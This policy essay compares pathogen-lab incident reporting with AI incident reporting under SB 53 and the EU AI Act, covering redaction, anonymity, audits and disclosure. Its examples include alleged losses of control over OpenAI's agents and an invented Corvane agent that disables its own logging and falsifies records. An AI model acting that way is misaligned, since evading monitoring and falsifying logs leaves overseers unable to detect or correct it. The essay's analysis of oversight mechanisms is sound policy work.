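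The outside investigators added independent evidence about what the agents did and why. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to METR's text, reposted by beSpacific (2026). They said that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they had agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had responded, so they could not determine what the company should have done after the May warnings. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious to independent investigators.

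The figure of more than 80 losses of control and the allegation about health databases come from the lawsuit. They are one side's claims, and the public has no list of the incidents to check them against. A trial could force OpenAI to produce such a list, though a judge might seal parts of it.

Official incident reports have added almost nothing to what the public knows. Cal OES has told the public only that the break-in fell below the threshold, and its first annual report in January does not have to mention events the office does not count as critical safety incidents.

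## Which parts of the pathogen model suit AI developers, and what could be published?

The public sees laboratories' accident notices only as annual totals, but the pathogen programme receives reports of many more failures than California or the EU is likely to. Its inspectors can also check those reports.

| | Select agent rules | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any theft, loss or release, even if nobody is hurt | Weight theft or loss of control that injures someone, harm from a catastrophic risk, or deception of the developer that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations |
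| Deadline | Immediate notice, then a written report within 7 days | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Without undue delay", which the Code of Practice turns into 2 to 15 days for its signatories |
| Recipient | CDC or the agriculture department | Cal OES, or another appropriate authority in 24-hour cases | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
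| Bar on disclosure | Federal agencies may not release the notice under FOIA | Cal OES may withhold the whole report from records requests | The Commission must protect interests such as security and trade secrets, and may have to release the rest |
| Aggregate publication | Annual public report | Annual report to the Legislature and Governor from January 2027, with no express duty to publish it | None required |
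| Inspection power | Yes, including unannounced visits | None | The Commission can demand documents and test models |

An AI regulator could adopt the pathogen rules' early reporting trigger and inspectors without their ban on disclosure. Laboratories would still have to report spills, and inspectors could still look for unreported ones, even if the notices were public.

California did nearly the opposite, keeping a records exemption in its bill but dropping independent third-party audits. The August version, outlined in Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025), had both. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists other late changes. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. They also required developers to send Cal OES confidential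 summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, rather than publish the assessments.

The harm requirement probably keeps the most information from the state. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting systems in nine American industries and cites a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1 percent did major harm. Nobody knows whether AI failures follow the same pattern, but if they do, a regulator that hears only about serious harm will miss most of the warnings.

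Companies also use exceptions to avoid reporting. Some US states excused companies from reporting a data breach if the stolen data was encrypted, and companies then did not report breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1 percent, according to research that Wei and Heim cite. SB 53 covers deception only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", so an AI developer's lawyers could similarly argue that an incident need not be reported.

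A reporting trigger modeled on the laboratory rules would need a definition of containment that fits software. A technician can see that a flask has broken outside the cabinet, but engineers may disagree about whether an agent that used a forgotten password has escaped. One workable test is whether the agent gained access its developer had not meant to give it. Corvane's agent would probably meet that test in January, when the fictional company first learned that its agents could reach the logging settings.

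### Which AI secrets resemble the location of a pathogen?

The select agent rules grew out of a fear that the wrong person would get hold of a pathogen. Edwin's slides on select agents, *Balancing Security and Transparency for BSAT Research*, include Larry Wayne Harris, who ordered plague bacteria in May 1995, in the programme's background. Congress passed the first controls the following year. The name of a laboratory that stores an agent is valuable to someone who wants to steal it.

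The names of AI developers are much less useful to a thief. The companies with the most capable models are already well known because they sell access to them.

Details of how Corvane guards its weights deserve more protection. Someone who copies the weights has everything needed to run the model, and Corvane may not notice because the original is still there. A description of which staff accounts can reach the files, or which alarm failed, could help a thief in the same way as a floor plan of the room where a lab stores its pathogens.

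An unrepaired flaw is also worth keeping secret, but for how long depends on the kind of flaw. Wei and Heim note that a company can patch a security hole, whereas a model's unsafe behaviour is probabilistic and harder to remove. If Corvane's agent reached the logging settings through an ordinary software bug, publishing the route stops being dangerous once the bug is fixed. If a particular wording makes the model ignore its restrictions, publishing it could be dangerous for as long as anyone uses the model. A time limit on secrecy would therefore need an exception for flaws that nobody can fix.

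A published incident report could disclose that a model has a dangerous capability without explaining how to use it. SB 53 already requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results, when they release a new frontier model. The state could hardly argue that the same facts are too dangerous to mention in an incident report, though it should withhold anything that would help someone build a weapon. For an unreleased model, however, even a general description of its capabilities could help a thief identify what is worth stealing.

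| Fact in Corvane's report | Laboratory equivalent | Would it help an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| How the agent reached the logging settings | A broken lock | Yes, until developers fix the weakness |
| How Corvane guards its weights | The security system around a freezer | Yes |
| What an unreleased model can do | Which agents a laboratory holds | Possibly |
| How the monitoring software works | An unpublished research method | Perhaps, though it would help a competitor more |
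| The nine hours before anyone noticed | The time a laboratory took to notice an exposure | Very little, once Corvane has improved its monitoring |
| What Corvane knew in January | Staff complaints before a spill | No, if the report leaves out the technical details |

Corvane would probably most like to hide what it knew in January, but it has no security reason to do so. The design of its monitoring software has commercial value, but protecting it requires removing only one paragraph of the report.

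This kind of overreach has hurt pathogen laboratories. Scott Becker headed the Association of Public Health Laboratories, whose members ran the laboratories that the secrecy was supposed to protect. Steenhuysen reports in *White House Issues Recommendations on Improving Biosafety at Federal Labs* that Becker said incidents had been "kept secret in the name of national security", and that scientists could not learn from each other's mistakes as a result.

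### Nobody else to ask for a copy

When CDC refuses to release an accident notice, a reporter can sometimes request it from the laboratory under a state records law. An activist group exposed the infection at Texas A&M this way. The Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered laboratories and other organisations at the end of 2024. State and local governments ran 29 percent of them, and another 36 percent were academic. Some of the universities are private, so between 29 and 65 percent of the registered organisations were public bodies subject to state records laws, though some states may exempt the documents.

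Companies and private non-profits made up 22 percent of the registered organisations and usually have no second route. The remaining 13 percent were federal bodies, which the disclosure bar covers.

Every large AI developer is in the same position as that 22 percent. If Cal OES withholds Corvane's report, nobody can use a records law to get Corvane's own copy. Similar wording in the two laws therefore keeps much more information from the public in California than it does for pathogens. Incidents that harm a public body could be an exception. If Corvane's agent broke into a state university, the university's account of the attack would be a public record, although the university might withhold parts of it for security reasons.

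Other people can supply some of the information that the records exemption hides. Whistleblowers are best placed to describe an incident with no outside victim, but they may be rare. The inspectors general of the health and agriculture departments run confidential channels for concerns about select agents. Together they have received no more than five reports in any year since 2015, even though 8,902 people had approval to handle the agents at the end of 2024. The low number might mean laboratories are well run, or that staff don't know about the channels or don't trust them. Late amendments to SB 53 removed contractors from its whistleblower protections. If Corvane used a contractor to maintain its logs, the person most likely to spot the false entries would have less protection than an employee on the safety team.

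Courts can force a company to hand over documents that records laws don't cover, but somebody must first have grounds to sue, and the documents may never become public. Wei and Heim describe manufacturers who used confidential settlements and broad protective orders to hide product defects from the public. A lawsuit is a fairly good substitute for an incident report when an AI agent has damaged another company, but almost useless when the agent has only deceived its own developer.

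Auditors can inspect a company before anything goes wrong, but their value depends on who decides what they may examine. Even the respected investigators who studied OpenAI's agents had agreed not to review the company's safeguards.

Victims can publish what they find, as Hugging Face did, but they usually see only their own side of an attack. People also notice failures that software misses. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 percent of incidents in a study of cloud services for generative AI.

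These substitutes work best once an incident has hurt someone outside the company. For a near miss inside Corvane, the public would depend almost entirely on an employee willing to speak or an auditor with wide access. An official inspector is therefore more valuable for AI than for pathogens.

### One incident among five companies

Pathogen officials can publish a fair amount without identifying anybody. In 2020, laboratories reported 158 releases, only one of which made a worker ill, according to USDA (2022). For 2024, the programme disclosed that 41 registered laboratories had offered people medical checks or treatment after releases, but it did not identify the laboratories.

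Suppose instead that SB 53 covers five large developers and that Cal OES announces one incident. A reader who knew nothing else would have a one in five chance of guessing the company, compared with one in 230 for a registered laboratory. A rival developer would know that it had not filed the report, so its chance would be one in four. If Cal OES added that the incident involved an AI agent doing internal research, and only two of the five companies used agents that way, the reader's chance would rise to one in two.

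The totals can also reveal how many incidents each company reported. If Cal OES reports zero incidents, everybody knows that no company reported any. If it reports one, the company that filed it learns that its four competitors reported none. The public can't tell which company filed the report, so suspicion also falls on the other four, and an innocent developer may well prefer a system that names the company responsible.

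Statisticians often deal with this problem by suppressing any category that contains too few cases. Suppose the minimum were five incidents. Registered laboratories filed 83 of the release reports in 2024, so if officials divided them among six causes, the categories would average about 14. If AI developers filed three reports in a year, Cal OES could not publish even the total under the same rule.

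The pathogen programme has the same difficulty with its most dangerous work. Only eight registered organisations operate at the highest level of containment, and only one is a private non-profit. An anonymous account of an accident "in the maximum-containment laboratory of a private non-profit" would identify that organisation.

Counting AI incidents is also difficult. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open question whether repeats of the same failure are one incident or many. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times, which could appear in an annual report as one incident or as more than 80. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) adds that researchers have not agreed how to compare incident data over time, so an apparent rise between two annual reports might come only from a change in counting.

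Promising anonymity to a large AI developer is therefore almost pointless. Wei and Heim found that anonymity matters most to individuals who fear reprisals. California could name the company in its public summaries, protect the names of employees such as Dana Ruiz, and focus on withholding technical details that would help an attacker.

### What might developers object to?

A developer would have reasonable grounds to resist being named, starting with liability. People who decline to report incidents often cite legal uncertainty and fear of being sued. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if the report were protected from legal discovery. The survey covers what individuals expected to do, not what companies did, but Corvane's lawyers would consider the same legal risk.

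A second objection is that publicity could leave investigators with less evidence, because firms that expect their documents to turn up in court sometimes write fewer of them. A duty to keep logs and incident records, like the one that signatories of the EU's Code accept, would partly solve this, but managers could still discuss a problem by telephone instead of in writing.

Developers are already reluctant to disclose how they train their models, and a company that discloses more than its competitors could put itself at a disadvantage. That is an argument for requiring all of them to publish. Companies have also asked how antitrust law applies when competitors share safety information, and Wei and Heim cite a 2023 submission to the US government by Anthropic on this question. Reporting to a government office that then publishes the lessons would avoid most of the antitrust problem, since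 competitors would not be dealing with each other directly.

Finally, developers can object that overlapping duties are a burden. In cybersecurity, 22 US federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements between them, some of which duplicate each other. A common form would help, and Sidhu and colleagues propose one for AI. Bommasani and colleagues also argued that incident reporting costs companies less than other kinds of regulation, because they bear the cost only when something goes wrong and officials can ask for less detail about minor events. That argument is weaker for a laboratory-style trigger, which would require reports quite often.

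### Splitting, redacting and delaying a report

The simplest improvement to SB 53 would be a report in two parts. The law would list the facts that go in the public part, and the company would put anything sensitive in the restricted part. Corvane's public part might contain:

- the company's name
- the date the incident began, the date Corvane discovered it and the date Corvane fixed the weakness
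- a one-sentence description: an agent in internal use disabled its own logging and falsified records
- the harm, if any
- the date of the first known warning, in this case January

The route the agent took, the design of the monitoring software and Ruiz's name would go in the restricted part. Corvane should be nearly as candid about technical matters, because it would know in advance that nobody outside government would read that part. But the arrangement would make the admission about January more painful, and Corvane might be tempted to define "warning" narrowly, so the definitions would have to be precise. Sidhu and colleagues point out that an incident's "end date" in a European Commission template could mean either the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

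Companies can exploit vague duties. When it was unclear which defect documents American carmakers had to give their safety regulator, some denied that defects existed or said the problems had nothing to do with safety. One of them later recalled vehicles for the problems the regulator had identified, as Wei and Heim recount.

A redacted narrative gives the public more context than a list of dates, but someone has to choose what to remove. Corvane will remove too much if it does the redacting, while Cal OES will need staff who can tell a dangerous detail from an embarrassing one. The select agent statute already relies on this kind of judgement when someone challenges a refusal of access to select agents. The U.S. Code lets a court allow the government to delete sensitive items from a document, or to replace them with a summary that the person can respond to. Congress evidently thought that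 officials could describe secret evidence without revealing it, at least under a judge's supervision.

In a 2015 internal review, CDC similarly recommended telling the public more about inspections and their findings without risking security, according to CIDRAP's *White House releases detailed lab biosafety plan*. In its plan of the same month, the White House asked laboratories to be as open as possible about the agents they used and the incidents they had, and asked the programme to publish annual totals. The plan did not change the bar on disclosing individual notices.

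Delayed release suits flaws that a company can repair. Cal OES might keep Corvane's report closed for six months and then publish it, unless the office explained in writing why a particular passage was still dangerous. The delay would lower the cost of reporting. In the earlier invented example, a public report cost the company $10 million and a confidential one $2 million. If a delay reduced the cost of a public report to $5 million, the company would report whenever the chance of discovery exceeded 24 percent, about halfway between the other two thresholds.

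Six months is a long time in AI, and customers might stop using the model before they learn of its failure. The delay should therefore apply only to the detailed account of the incident, not to the basic facts. For example, customers could learn in March that Corvane had an incident, then read how it happened in September.

### Who else could check the reports?

An independent investigator would be most useful after the few incidents too serious for a reporting form. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends an investigative safety board to find the root causes of significant AI incidents. The usual example is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air crashes but cannot regulate or fine anyone. Wei and Heim say that this lack of power makes companies more willing to take part, and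 that companies also want access to what the NTSB learns. Federal law keeps the NTSB's reports out of evidence in lawsuits for damages, although the underlying facts remain available to both sides.

An AI board like this could publish a full account of a break-in while a separate regulator decided on penalties. Corvane might speak more freely to investigators who could not punish it, as long as they did not simply pass its statements to the Attorney General. The board would still need legal power to demand logs and interview staff, because a company that controls what investigators see can largely determine what they conclude. Richard Ebright, a chemist at Rutgers University, wanted something comparable for pathogens. CIDRAP reports that he was disappointed when the 2015 plan left oversight with CDC and the agriculture department, which ran their own laboratories.

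Legislators could check the regulator without making every report public. SB 53 permits Cal OES to send incident reports to legislators, and a small amendment could require it to send each one to a few designated members within, say, 30 days. Those members could at least notice if Cal OES had received a serious report and done nothing. Developers would worry about leaks, so they might be slightly less candid.

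A yearly summary is a weaker check, as the pathogen programme shows. On 16 March 2017, John Greenewald, who runs the document archive The Black Vault, filed a FOIA request for all of the programme's annual reports to Congress. CDC replied on 12 April with 38 pages, which he posted under the title *Report to Congress on Thefts, Losses, or Releases of Select Agents*. Those pages had to cover about 13 years of accidents, including nearly four years in the first report alone. Legislators could not have learned much about any single accident from an average of three pages a year.

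Audits for unreported incidents would improve scrutiny the most, because they would check what developers leave out as well as what they report. The Federal Select Agent Program carried out 196 inspections in 2024, nearly one for each registered organisation. In 2025 it issued 164 final inspection reports, taking an average of 19 working days over each. Because there are only a handful of large developers, California could inspect them all every year with a small staff, though the staff would need rare and expensive skills.

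An auditor can also estimate how much nobody has found. Suppose Corvane reports 6 incidents in a year. Auditors search its logs and find 10, of which 3 are among the 6 that Corvane reported. If the two searches were independent, Corvane caught and reported about 3 in every 10 incidents, so its 6 reports suggest a true total of

6 × 10 / 3 = 20.

Both searches will probably tend to find the same obvious incidents, which would make the estimate too low. Even so, the public would learn more about Corvane from a published reporting rate of 30 percent than from the number 6. Researchers have estimated reporting rates in other fields. One study that Wei and Heim cite put the rate for collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft at 91 percent. Regular audits would also give Corvane a reason to be candid, since it could no longer assume that an incident with no outside witness would stay hidden.

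### Would an anonymous system work for AI?

Several expert groups have wanted laboratories to have a reporting system like the one NASA runs for pilots. In 2010 GAO's *Biological Laboratories* advised Congress on the features of a national safety reporting system for laboratories, including an industry-wide body to distribute the lessons. In September 2014, after the accidents at CDC, White House staff asked the Federal Experts Security Advisory Panel, a group of government specialists, to find gaps in the safety and security of select agent work. The panel finished its report that December, according to ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. The report proposed a voluntary system through which laboratories could report incidents anonymously and without punishment. Nearly 12 years later, in a draft policy of August 2026, NIH was still only proposing a data centre of that kind.

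An anonymous reporting system is attractive to a technician who has pricked a finger and told nobody. It does less for public scrutiny, because nobody can ask the reporter questions or confirm that the event took place. NASA avoids this problem by removing a pilot's name from the report only after any follow-up call.

A reporting system modelled on NASA's may attract few participants. NASA also runs the Federal Railroad Administration's confidential system for reporting close calls on the railways. Only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined it, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be keener to join. Developers compete fiercely and have almost no trade unions, which help to run some of aviation's other reporting programmes.

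*Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (Robusto, 2025) proposes a voluntary national hub for AI incidents. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues) argues for reporting like that used in medicine for harmful side effects, because many risks of AI appear only after a model is in use. Either system could collect accounts from users, researchers and victims who have no obligations to the developer. A voluntary system could not replace a legal duty on developers, who have the most to lose from a report.

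Wei and Heim observe that a single reporting system rarely both helps an industry learn and holds companies to account, and they suggest building separate ones. AI developers could be legally required to report serious incidents to a regulator, with part of each report made public and naming the company. Individual employees could report near misses to a body that has no power to punish and would remove the employees' names.

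Ruiz could then report the logging weakness in January, before the agent exploited it. The body that received her report could warn other developers about the weakness but would have to leave out almost everything else, because a few details would let her colleagues recognise Corvane and perhaps her.
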